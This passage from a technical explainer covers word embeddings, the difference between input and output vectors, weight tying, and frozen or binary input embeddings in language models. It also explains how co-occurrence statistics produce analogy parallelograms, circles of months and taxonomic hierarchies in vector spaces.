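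The input and output vectors score about the same on SimLex-999, but the output vectors score much higher on relatedness, almost as high as skip-gram. This may be because an output vector has to fit the network's final vector $\mathbf{h}$, which reflects the text so far and therefore its topic. *Coffee* and *cup* are both likely words in a passage about breakfast, so their output vectors should both have a high dot product with $\mathbf{h}$ there.

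Unusually, though, this model computes each word's input vector from its letters instead of learning a separate vector for each word. This probably explains its high score on Rare Words, since rare words often share letter sequences with common ones. It could also lower the relatedness score, because related words like *coffee* and *cup* can have different spellings. But Pythia's input embeddings are learned directly and are also much better at similarity than relatedness, so spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

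Derby and colleagues also tested the vectors on sentences, by averaging the word vectors in each sentence and training classifiers on the averages. Here the input vectors often did better. They gave 79.6% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 75.4% for the output vectors and 71.4% for skip-gram. At recognising paraphrases, the input vectors scored 73.2%, the output vectors 68.6% and skip-gram 66.5%. A classifier would also get 66.5% by calling every pair a paraphrase.

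Comparing two sentences depends a lot on which words they contain, and probes could recover those words more easily from the input vectors. The output vectors were better for finding the tense of the main verb and whether its subject was singular or plural. These properties help determine whether a word fits the text before it, so the output vectors must encode them.

### Input vectors get less training

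The input vectors were also worse at capturing word similarity in a smaller LSTM model with ordinary input rows. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) trained this model and skip-gram on text8, a small sample of Wikipedia, along with a version of each that used one matrix for both input and output (weight tying).

| Model and test | Input | Output | Tied |
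|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, SimLex-999 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Skip-gram, MEN | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, SimLex-999 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| LSTM, MEN | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Skip-gram's two matrices are about equally good, as one would expect, since the method connects them only through a dot product. In the LSTM model, the output vectors are much better, probably because the input vectors of rare words get so few updates. On an even smaller news corpus, the LSTM's input vectors had a correlation of only 0.02 with the human similarity ratings in SimLex-999, compared with 0.13 for its output vectors.

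More text should therefore help the input vectors catch up. In Derby and colleagues' model, which was trained on a billion words, the input vectors caught up on SimLex-999. The model also used spelling, which could have helped because words that share letters share some of their training.

### Swapping the two roles

Derby and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of vector are interchangeable. They used each set of vectors as the input matrix, the output matrix or both in a new LSTM language model, and froze the vectors so that training could change only the rest of the network. They trained the models on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text.

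The results are in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 57 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Frozen vectors | Used as input | Used as output | Used as both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 59.3 | 67.4 | 65.3 |
| GloVe | 63.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| FastText | 60.2 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
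| Language model, input | 57.2 | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| Language model, output | 58.1 | 56.0 | 53.3 |

The output vectors do almost as well as the input vectors in the input role, but the input vectors do about 10 points worse than the output vectors in the output role. Vectors from the three other methods are also passable as inputs and poor as outputs. This fits the earlier argument that next-word prediction constrains the output vectors directly but leaves the input vectors largely free.

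The test may also have put skip-gram and GloVe at a disadvantage because the new models had no bias for each word in the output layer. The frozen vectors therefore had to supply word frequency, which both methods largely leave out of their vectors. But the original language model did have these biases, so its output vectors didn't have to encode frequency either.

### What the output vectors' cosines miss

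The output matrix contains more information about similarity than its cosines show. For each word $y$, Derby and colleagues searched for the final vector $\mathbf{h}$ that would make the model most confident that $y$ comes next, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on the vector's squared length. In other words, they maximised

$$p_y(\mathbf{h})-\lambda\,\|\mathbf{h}\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

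$$\mathbf{h}=\frac{p_y}{2\lambda}\Big(\mathbf{y}-\sum_c p_c\,\mathbf{c}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the word's output vector and the sum is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The new vector therefore points from that average towards the word's own output vector.

The new vectors correlated with SimLex-999 at 0.486, up from 0.417 for the output vectors, and with WordSim relatedness at 0.614, up from 0.543. Both scores were the highest in the study. The new vectors also did well in all three roles in the frozen test.

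The calculation of these vectors uses only the output matrix and its biases, and no text passes through the network. The extra information must therefore have been in the output layer already, although Derby and colleagues treat the vectors as a stand-in for what the model's layers compute. Subtracting the average probably removes features that many output vectors share, which can otherwise dominate the cosine.

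### What happens when the two roles share a matrix

Weight tying saves a lot of memory in small models. In Pythia-70M, which doesn't use it, the two matrices hold 73% of all parameters. Press and Wolf found that tying also improved predictions. In their larger LSTM model, it cut parameters from 66 million to 51 million and lowered perplexity on new text from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so tying seems to have helped by reducing overfitting.

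Tying hurts skip-gram because a word rarely occurs right next to itself, but a single vector can't have a negative dot product with itself, so training pushes the vectors to be short. In a language model, the layers change the input vector before the model compares it with the output vectors, so the problem largely disappears.

Press and Wolf tested whether a tied matrix is more like the input matrix or the output matrix of an untied model. They calculated the cosine of every pair of words in each matrix, then correlated the cosines between matrices. In the small LSTM model, the tied matrix correlated at 0.65 with the output matrix and 0.31 with the input matrix.

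Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found the same in transformers. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, and also compared GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, with Pythia-2.8B, which isn't. Separately trained models can store the same information along different directions, so for each pair they first found the linear map that best turned one matrix into the other. They then averaged the cosine between each token's vectors in the two matrices.

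| Matrices compared | OLMo | GPT-Neo and Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Tied and untied output | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Tied and untied input | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 |

The tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix in both comparisons. In the tied OLMo model, 73% of a token's ten nearest neighbours are the same as in the untied output matrix, and 50% are the same as in the untied input matrix. The untied output matrix is closer to the untied input matrix than the tied matrix is, so the tied matrix's use as an input has little visible effect on it.

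The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, which could have affected the comparison. But different training text should make the tied matrix less like both untied matrices, so it doesn't easily explain why the tied matrix matches one so much better than the other. GPT-Neo and Pythia share a training dataset and show the same pattern, although the gap is smaller.

Studies of "the embeddings" in tied models, such as GPT-2, therefore mostly describe what the model needs to predict a word rather than to read one.

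### Are larger gradients the reason?

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the bias to the size of the gradients. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the shared matrix's gradient in the first 1,000 steps came from its output role. In the untied model, the output matrix also changed faster than the input matrix. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine between a token's vector and its random starting value was 0.56 in the output matrix and 0.87 in the input matrix.

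They then trained another tied model and multiplied the input side's gradients by five. After 10,000 steps, they compared both tied models with the untied one at the same stage:

| Tied model | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gradients | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

The matrix moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly, and each result comes from a single run. If the output side normally supplies 70% of the gradient, multiplying the input side's gradient by five should raise its share to about two-thirds. Yet the matrix stayed much closer to the output matrix.

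However, this test could hardly have shown a large shift, because the untied input matrix was still close to its random starting values after 10,000 steps, and no other training run could reproduce those values. The alignment also creates some similarity. Two unrelated tables of random numbers the size of OLMo-1B's would score about 0.17 after the best possible rotation, so 0.216 is not far above chance.

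A better explanation may be that the two roles have different requirements. In Derby and colleagues' frozen test, output vectors worked well as inputs, but input vectors worked badly as outputs. A shared matrix can therefore suit the output role better than the input role with little loss in performance, and training would favour this even if the two gradients were the same size.

Tying the input and output embeddings does seem to have a drawback. Lopardo and colleagues trained a linear map at each layer to approximate the model's final prediction from that layer's vectors. At the input, the approximation differed from the final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. They conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less to the prediction, but note that later layers may make up for it.

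In the one comparison cited, separating a multilingual model's input and output matrices had a small effect on performance, raising its average score from 62.3 to 62.7. Tying also saves proportionally less memory in larger models, so many designers now tie only the smaller ones. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied.

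### Input vectors made from pictures

If the layers can adapt to almost any input vectors, a model should be able to learn with vectors that contain no information about meaning. To test this, Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, drew each token as a small black-and-white image and compressed the images into vectors of 1,024 numbers, which he kept fixed during training. The compression used principal component analysis, a method closely related to SVD. The models had up to half a billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens.

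In the main comparison, the loss of the model with frozen embeddings fell almost as it did in an otherwise identical model with trainable embeddings. A smaller model learned even when its frozen vectors came from images of random noise, although it took 5 to 10 times as long.

The paper's most striking claim has weaker support. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model with frozen vectors scored 22.3% and the one with trainable vectors 11.4%. The questions have four options, so guessing would get 25%, and neither score is evidence of knowledge. Bochkov suggests that trainable embeddings do worse because they have to represent both what a token looks like and what it means, and the two goals interfere. But a score as low as 11% suggests a problem with how the model gave its answers or how they were scored. In a later paper, Bochkov accepts that near-chance scores can't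 establish that two models are equally capable.

The experiment shows that a language model doesn't need meaningful input vectors, because its layers can learn what each token means as long as the token's vector identifies it. Bochkov also concludes that meaning is not a property of the embedding matrix. That doesn't follow, because a model may store information in its input vectors when it can, even if it could have stored that information elsewhere.

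Bochkov's own plots suggest that this does happen. In the trained embeddings of Mistral Nemo, an ordinary language model, numbers, professions and animals each tend to lie close together. The frozen image vectors instead cluster by token length.

Images of words also carry some information about meaning. *Teach* and *teacher*, for example, look alike and have related meanings. Such clues can be more useful in some writing systems, such as Chinese, where many characters share components. *Full Glyph Images Beat Token Embeddings* (2026) reports that images worked better than token embeddings for Chinese, but that the advantage did not carry over directly to English.

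### Replacing each vector with a number

Bochkov later removed the visual clues too. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026), each of 65,536 tokens has a fixed 16-digit binary number, repeated 64 times to fill a vector of 1,024 entries. Three models with these codes reached an average perplexity of 2.36, against 2.44 for three models with trainable embeddings. Models of the same kind differed by more than the gap between these averages, so the result is best read as a tie. The models with fixed codes also had 12.5% fewer trainable parameters.

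The tie did not hold in larger models. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. These are the scores for four of them on choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag), choosing how to do an everyday physical task (PIQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA):

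| Input vectors | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 57.79% | 72.69% | 47.72% |
| Binary codes | 52.40% | 70.51% | 42.75% |
| Binary codes, one extra layer | 52.85% | 70.46% | 42.85% |
| Binary codes, scaled to equal length | 53.34% | 71.49% | 44.52% |

The model with trainable embeddings did best on all three tests. The extra layer brought the number of trainable parameters to within 2% of that model's but barely narrowed the performance gap, so parameter count doesn't fully explain the advantage.

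More training didn't close the gap either. On HellaSwag, the model with trainable embeddings scored higher halfway through training than any of the others did at the end. On LAMBADA, its lead over the best model with fixed codes grew from 1.5 to 3.2 points in the second half of training. However, each model was trained only once, and Bochkov now treats whether trainable input vectors are useful as a separate question from whether they are necessary.

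These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from meaning, because binary codes have a disadvantage besides lacking it. Tokens 8 and 9, for example, differ in only one of their 16 digits, so they start with similar vectors whatever they mean, and the layers have to learn to separate them. Frozen random vectors would avoid most of this problem, but Bochkov leaves that comparison for later work. It is also unclear why images of random noise slowed training so much in the first study when arbitrary binary codes didn't in the second.

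### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) did the opposite. They gave the layers random weights, froze them and trained only the embeddings (the input matrix, the output matrix and the vectors that mark each token's position). A two-layer model of this kind learned to add 10-digit numbers perfectly. A larger one, trained on the children's stories in TinyStories, produced grammatical but mostly nonsensical text.

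Another experiment measured how many arbitrary facts the embeddings could hold. Each fact assigned a random number to one of about 262,000 pairs of numbers. A fully trained two-layer model learned 80.5% of them, while a model with random layers learned only 4.5%. The model with random layers had fewer trainable parameters, which explains part of the gap, but it also stored much less in each one, at 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 in the fully trained model. Embeddings can evidently supply a good deal of grammar, but they store facts about particular combinations of words poorly.

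Training the embeddings seems to matter less for translation. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) froze different parts of a Turkish–English transformer at their random starting values and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. The fully trained model scored 24.3, compared with 22.6 when the embeddings were frozen and 4.4 with only the embeddings trained.

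In language modelling, however, Bogoychev found that the embeddings were the most important part to train. Bogoychev's models used tied matrices, so freezing the embeddings also froze the output vectors, whereas all of Bochkov's models with binary codes had a separate, trainable output matrix. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict. The output vectors may therefore be essential to a language model, which would fit the results of Derby and colleagues' frozen test.

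### What the layers add

Only the layers can determine which sense of *bank* a sentence uses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a score based on cosine similarity to measure how strongly the vectors at each layer reflect the word's identity. In GPT-2, the score falls from 0.74 at the start to 0.29 at the last layer. The scores for Pythia-12B and Llama 2 13B start above 0.9 and fall to similarly low values.

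The training objective may affect what happens in the last layers. ELECTRA is trained to detect which words in a text are replacements. Its score falls to a low of 0.25 about halfway up, then climbs back to 0.54. Unlike GPT-2, which has to predict the next word, ELECTRA has to classify the current one, so it makes sense for that word's identity to become important again at the end.

Even in next-word models, a word's identity doesn't fade steadily from layer to layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to identify the input token from its vector at each layer. This was easy in the earliest layers, harder in the middle, somewhat easier after that, and harder again near the end. A probe may still be able to identify the word even when a cosine-based score is low.

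In next-word models, information about a word's meaning in context seems to peak in fairly early layers. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, who probed the 32 layers of a Llama 2 model. In one test, which was to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the best layers were around the sixth to the eighth. In models that read the text on both sides of a word, later layers are usually more informative. The input matrix and the final layer are therefore not necessarily the best places to study what a next-word model encodes about a word.

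The layers also have to work out who did what to whom. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain exactly the same input embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small transformers on Wikipedia and froze their layers. They then trained the token embeddings and a simple linear output to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. As a baseline, they did the same with random layers. The scores measure the overlap with the correct answer:

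| Parameters in the layers | Random layers, frozen | Trained layers, frozen | Everything retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The embeddings could adapt to the task in every case, so the difference of 12 to 19 points between the first two columns of scores comes from what the layers learned by predicting the next word. The models, particularly the larger ones, improved much further when the layers could also learn the task. Next-word training had therefore given the layers some information about who did what, but either not all that the task required or not in a form that a linear output could use.

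## Why do different objectives produce the same analogies, circles and hierarchies?

Very different methods often produce word vectors with the same geometry. *King* − *man* + *woman* is near *queen* with skip-gram, GloVe and compressed co-occurrence counts. The twelve months form a circle, both in vectors computed from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts and inside a next-word model. Words for living things separate into plants and animals, and then into finer groups. None of the objectives explicitly requires these patterns. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute all three to how often pairs of words occur together in text. The argument is strong for skip-gram, whose objective depends only on these pair frequencies, and weaker for language models.

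### What word2vec keeps when it compresses

In skip-gram with negative sampling, the ideal dot products equal PMI minus a constant, but vectors with a few hundred entries can't reproduce the whole PMI table. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, work out which part of the table survives. They replace word2vec's loss with a simpler formula that is accurate when dot products are small, give every pair of words the same total weight, and use one vector per word for both roles. Training then amounts to a least-squares compression of the table

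$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of all word pairs made up of $i$ and $j$, and $P_iP_j$ is the share expected by chance. Each entry is the difference between the two, divided by their average. *Coffee* and *cup* co-occur ten times as often as expected by chance, so their entry is 9/5.5, or about 1.64.

For weak associations, $M^{\star}$ is almost the same as PMI. A pair that co-occurs 10% more often than chance has a value of about 0.095 in both. But PMI is unbounded, whereas $M^{\star}$ lies between −2 and 2, so a pair that never co-occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity. *Coffee* and *Trieste* still score higher than *coffee* and *cup*, but by only 0.21 with $M^{\star}$, compared with 0.92 with PMI.

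Karkada and colleagues compared the methods on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 entries per vector:

| Vectors | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| $M^{\star}$, compressed directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| PPMI, compressed directly | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
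| PMI, compressed directly | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Embeddings made by compressing $M^{\star}$, which involves no prediction, nearly match word2vec on analogies. PPMI does as well as the others on human ratings but scores about 16 points lower on analogies. PMI fails because the extreme values of word pairs that hardly ever co-occur dominate the least-squares fit.

The compression keeps the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list $\mathbf{v}$ with one weight for each word. To check whether a list qualifies, replace each word's weight with a sum over all words, multiplying each word's weight by its entry in the first word's row. If the new list is the old one multiplied by a single number $\lambda$, the list is an eigenvector and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue:

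$$M^{\star}\mathbf{v}=\lambda\mathbf{v}$$

Eigenvectors are the same kind of pattern that SVD finds, and a large eigenvalue means a strong pattern. Words with large weights of the same sign tend to occur together, while words with opposite signs tend to avoid each other. The vector of word $i$ has one entry per pattern:

$$\mathbf{w}_i=\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\;\sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\;\dots\big)$$

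Training might rotate this list, but that doesn't change any cosine.

The three strongest patterns in Wikipedia correspond to biography (mostly people's names), government and geography, while the hundredth strongest has no obvious theme. A model trained from small starting values learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first.

The proof depends on weighting all word pairs equally. Nobody has a formula for the vectors under arbitrary weights. Word2vec's subsampling comes close to equal weighting, which probably explains why the simplified version approximates word2vec so well. Karkada and colleagues did not include GloVe in the comparison.

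### How attributes make parallelograms

If king − man + woman equals queen exactly, the four word vectors form a parallelogram. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain this by treating each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. They assume each attribute multiplies the chance of a co-occurrence by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes.

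Suppose *throne* occurs near royal words 4 times as often as chance predicts and near other words half as often. Suppose also that being male multiplies the figure by 1.5 and being female by 0.5. Then we get:

| Word | Observed count relative to chance | PMI with *throne* |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 1.79 |
| *queen* | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.69 |
| *man* | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | −0.29 |
| *woman* | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | −1.39 |

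In the last column, king − man + woman is 1.79 + 0.29 − 1.39 = 0.69, the value for *queen*. The logarithm turns multiplied factors into added ones, so the sum matches *queen* in every column of the PMI table. Without the logarithm, the sum would be 5.5, while the value for *queen* would be 2. With $M^{\star}$, the sum would be 0.51 and the value for *queen* 0.67, which are close but not equal.

The parallelogram survives compression because each entry of a word's vector is a weighted sum of that word's row. The eigenvector equation gives, for the pattern $\mathbf{v}$,

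$$\sqrt{\lambda}\,v(i)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sum_j M_{ij}\,v(j)$$

The weights $v(j)/\sqrt{\lambda}$ are the same for every word $i$, so if the row of *queen* equals the row of *king* minus that of *man* plus that of *woman*, the same equation holds for their vectors, however many patterns one keeps.

Two earlier theories explain analogies without assuming a fixed list of attributes. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions that the co-occurrence counts within and between word pairs, such as *king*–*queen* and *man*–*woman*, must meet for an analogy to hold. *Analogies Explained* (2019) starts from paraphrase, where one word can stand in for a combination of others, and works out the errors that remain when the match is imperfect. Korchinski and colleagues make the stronger assumption that such a list exists, but it gives a reason for text to contain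 these regularities and predicts which patterns carry them.

On Wikipedia, vectors built from the logarithms of the co-occurrence ratios completed more analogies than vectors built from the ratios themselves, as the theory predicts. Analogies also survive missing words and noise in simulations. In one simulation with 12 attributes, they still worked very well after Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest.

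Real attributes are not fully independent, and words such as *bank* have several meanings with different attributes. The 2025 word2vec study shows the effect. For each relation, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs, such as *went* and *going*, and compared the differences between their vectors. The differences had a common direction plus large, apparently random variation, or noise. A few strong patterns supplied most of the common direction. Adding weaker patterns strengthened that direction relative to the noise at first, but later patterns added mainly noise.

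### Correct answers without parallel differences

A high analogy score doesn't prove that the vectors form parallelograms. Linzen raised this objection in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016). To complete "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to …", the standard method adds the difference between *debugging* and *debug* to *scream*. If that difference is small, the result is close to *scream*, and the nearest other word may well be *screaming*. The method would then get the right answer even if the difference pointed in the wrong direction. Linzen proposed comparing scores with baselines that leave out the difference, and found that nearest-neighbour searches were competitive on the Google categories.

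The usual exclusion of question words makes this worse. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ be *debug* and *debugging*, and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}'$ be *scream* and *screaming*, all with length 1. The method scores a candidate by its dot product with $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{a}'-\mathbf{a}$. For *screaming* to beat *scream* itself, we need

$$(\mathbf{b}'-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}'-\mathbf{a})>1-\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{b}'=\tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{b}'-\mathbf{b}\|^2$$

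If the two differences are equally long, the angle between them has to be less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). The angle between real differences is usually larger. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) reports that they are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they are more parallel than differences between randomly matched words. Excluding *scream* removes the word that would otherwise usually be chosen.

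*The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found that two better-performing alternatives to the standard method also depend on how similar the words are, and argued against using analogies as a benchmark. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as the words in a question get further apart.

Words have more room to spread out in vectors with more dimensions, so *Tokyo* has fewer close competitors. Karkada and colleagues found that as dimensions were added, Japan + Paris − France could move further from *Tokyo* and still have *Tokyo* as its nearest word. The scores of 66.3% for $M^{\star}$ and 68.0% for word2vec are still good evidence that the two sets of vectors are alike, because both were scored on the same test, but they are poor evidence of how exact the parallelograms are. The common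 direction among differences is a more direct measure, and it supports a weak version of the theory, in which the differences share a direction but with a lot of noise around it.

### Why the months form a circle

Gender is treated as having two values, male and female, but the time of year varies continuously. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the association between two months depends only on the time between them. *January* and *February* would then be as strongly associated as *July* and *August*, or as *December* and *January*, which are also one month apart.

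To see what follows, number the months from 1 to 12 and let $c_d$ be the entry of $M^{\star}$ for two months that are $d$ months apart. Now give month $m$ the weight $\cos(30km°)$, a wave that repeats $k$ times a year. The two months at distance $d$ from month $m$ contribute

$$c_d\big[\cos(30k(m+d)°)+\cos(30k(m-d)°)\big]=2c_d\cos(30kd°)\,\cos(30km°)$$

The result is the original weight of month $m$ times a number that doesn't depend on $m$. The same is true at every distance, so the wave is an eigenvector of the table of months, with eigenvalue

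$$\lambda_k=c_0+2\sum_{d=1}^{5}c_d\cos(30kd°)+c_6\cos(180k°)$$

A sine wave works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue. Most waves therefore come in pairs.

Suppose, to have simple numbers, that a month's association with itself is 1 and that the association halves with each further month of distance. The eigenvalues are:

| Waves per year | Number of patterns | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.95 |
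| 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 |

The first pattern gives every month the same weight, so it disappears when we subtract the months' average vector. The strongest remaining patterns are the cosine and sine that repeat once a year. They give month $m$ the coordinates

$$0.575\,\big(\cos(30m°),\;\sin(30m°)\big)$$

The twelve months are points on a circle, in calendar order and 30 degrees apart. Slow waves dominate because neighbouring months have similar weights in them and reinforce each other, whereas in a fast wave they partly cancel out.

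In this example, the circle accounts for only 44% of the months' squared distance from their average, and the pair of waves that repeats twice a year accounts for another 22%. Adding one wave from the second pair as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this saddle shape in language models.

Years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples, from which a linear probe can recover the date. For places, it predicts patterns that change gradually across the map.

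### Predicted and measured shapes

Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The association between two months did depend mainly on the time between them, and it fell roughly exponentially as that time increased. The biggest exception was each month's association with itself, which shifts all the eigenvalues of the months' table by the same amount and leaves the patterns unchanged. The months formed the predicted circle, and the years 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, where association doesn't depend mainly on the time between years because Wikipedia has so many articles about the war years.

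*May* was out of place because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when finding the main directions. The theory also predicted the relative strengths of the waves better than their absolute sizes, partly because its simplest version omits the real table's many negative eigenvalues.

These vectors were computed directly from $M^{\star}$ rather than by running word2vec, so the test mainly shows that Wikipedia has the assumed regularity. The link to word2vec depends on the similarity found in 2025.

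Researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal vectors at the last token. The months again formed a ring. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns in the vectors varied gradually across the map, much as the theory predicts. These vectors come from the model's layers, not from its input matrix, and the prompt identifies the word as a month. Without that context, *May* was out of place in the ring at every layer.

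Some of the structure in Gemma's vectors came from how it splits text into tokens rather than from meaning. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors. The strongest pattern among the states separated those with two-token names, such as *New York*, from the others. Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out of the comparison.

### Why the circle survives without the months' own pairs

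The circle doesn't come only from months occurring near each other. Karkada and colleagues tested this. Their abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the table, setting the 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. They then computed vectors with 1,000 entries. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the values that had been removed.

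The circle survives because many other words depend on the season. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, while *beach* occurs more often near *August*. *December* and *January* therefore have similar rows even when the entry for that pair is zero. The seasonal patterns in the full table include all these words, and the patterns' eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 entries that pair months with each other can shift an eigenvalue by only a limited amount, so with enough seasonal words the patterns hardly change.

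Compression is essential here because vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce its zeros. Shorter vectors can't store each entry separately, so they fill in the months' associations from the general seasonal pattern. LSA did the same for *human* and *user* in the memo titles.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The circle reappeared when the table contained only the months and ten seasonal words, with the months' own entries still set to zero. When the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words for their strong links with the months, so the experiment shows that such words are enough to produce the circle, but it doesn't show that all parts of the vocabulary help equally.

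To study analogies, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as *Lisbon* and *Portugal*, from a corpus of web text and retrained CBOW. In a harsher version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's vocabulary. In a third, they compensated for the harsher removal by adding other sentences that contained the words separately.

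| Relation | All sentences | Pairs removed | Any two words removed | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 33.6% |
| Family | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 83.1% |
| Average of six Google relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 42.7% |

Most of the accuracy survived. The score on capitals fell by almost a third even with replacement sentences, so the direct pairs evidently matter there. Having less text about each word can also lower accuracy. On separate questions about people and their occupations, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 12.0% after the harsh removal but only to 34.9% with replacements.

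Chiang and colleagues excluded the question words from the possible answers, so nearest neighbours in the embedding space probably helped keep the scores high. Still, a model trained without any sentence containing both *Lisbon* and *Portugal* can place them correctly from the other words that appear near each one, as it can with months.

### How a taxonomy unfolds

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same approach to categories within categories. They use WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges words in a tree, where an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. The distance between two words is the number of steps between them in the tree. They assume that the average association between words falls as this distance grows, and co-occurrence data support this assumption.

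Consider a tree with *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, then *flower* and *tree* under *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* under *animal*. Nava and Wyart fit the associations in this tree with the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the distance. From this curve, the strongest patterns are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
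| *Flower* against *tree* | 1.80 |
| *Bird* against *fish* | 1.80 |

The second pattern is stronger than the last two because nearby words with the same sign reinforce each other. It gives the three plant words positive weights, the three animal words negative weights and *organism* zero. *Plant* and *tree* therefore reinforce *flower*, while *bird* and *fish* offset this only slightly because they are four steps away. In the pattern that separates *flower* from *tree*, no other word reinforces either one, and the two partly cancel each other out. Nava and Wyart prove that broader splits are at least as strong as narrower ones in any regular tree of this kind, as long as associations stay positive and fall with distance.

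An embedding with few entries should therefore separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Since word2vec learns strong patterns first, the broad split should also appear earlier in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's two-layer transformer learned its categories in the same order.

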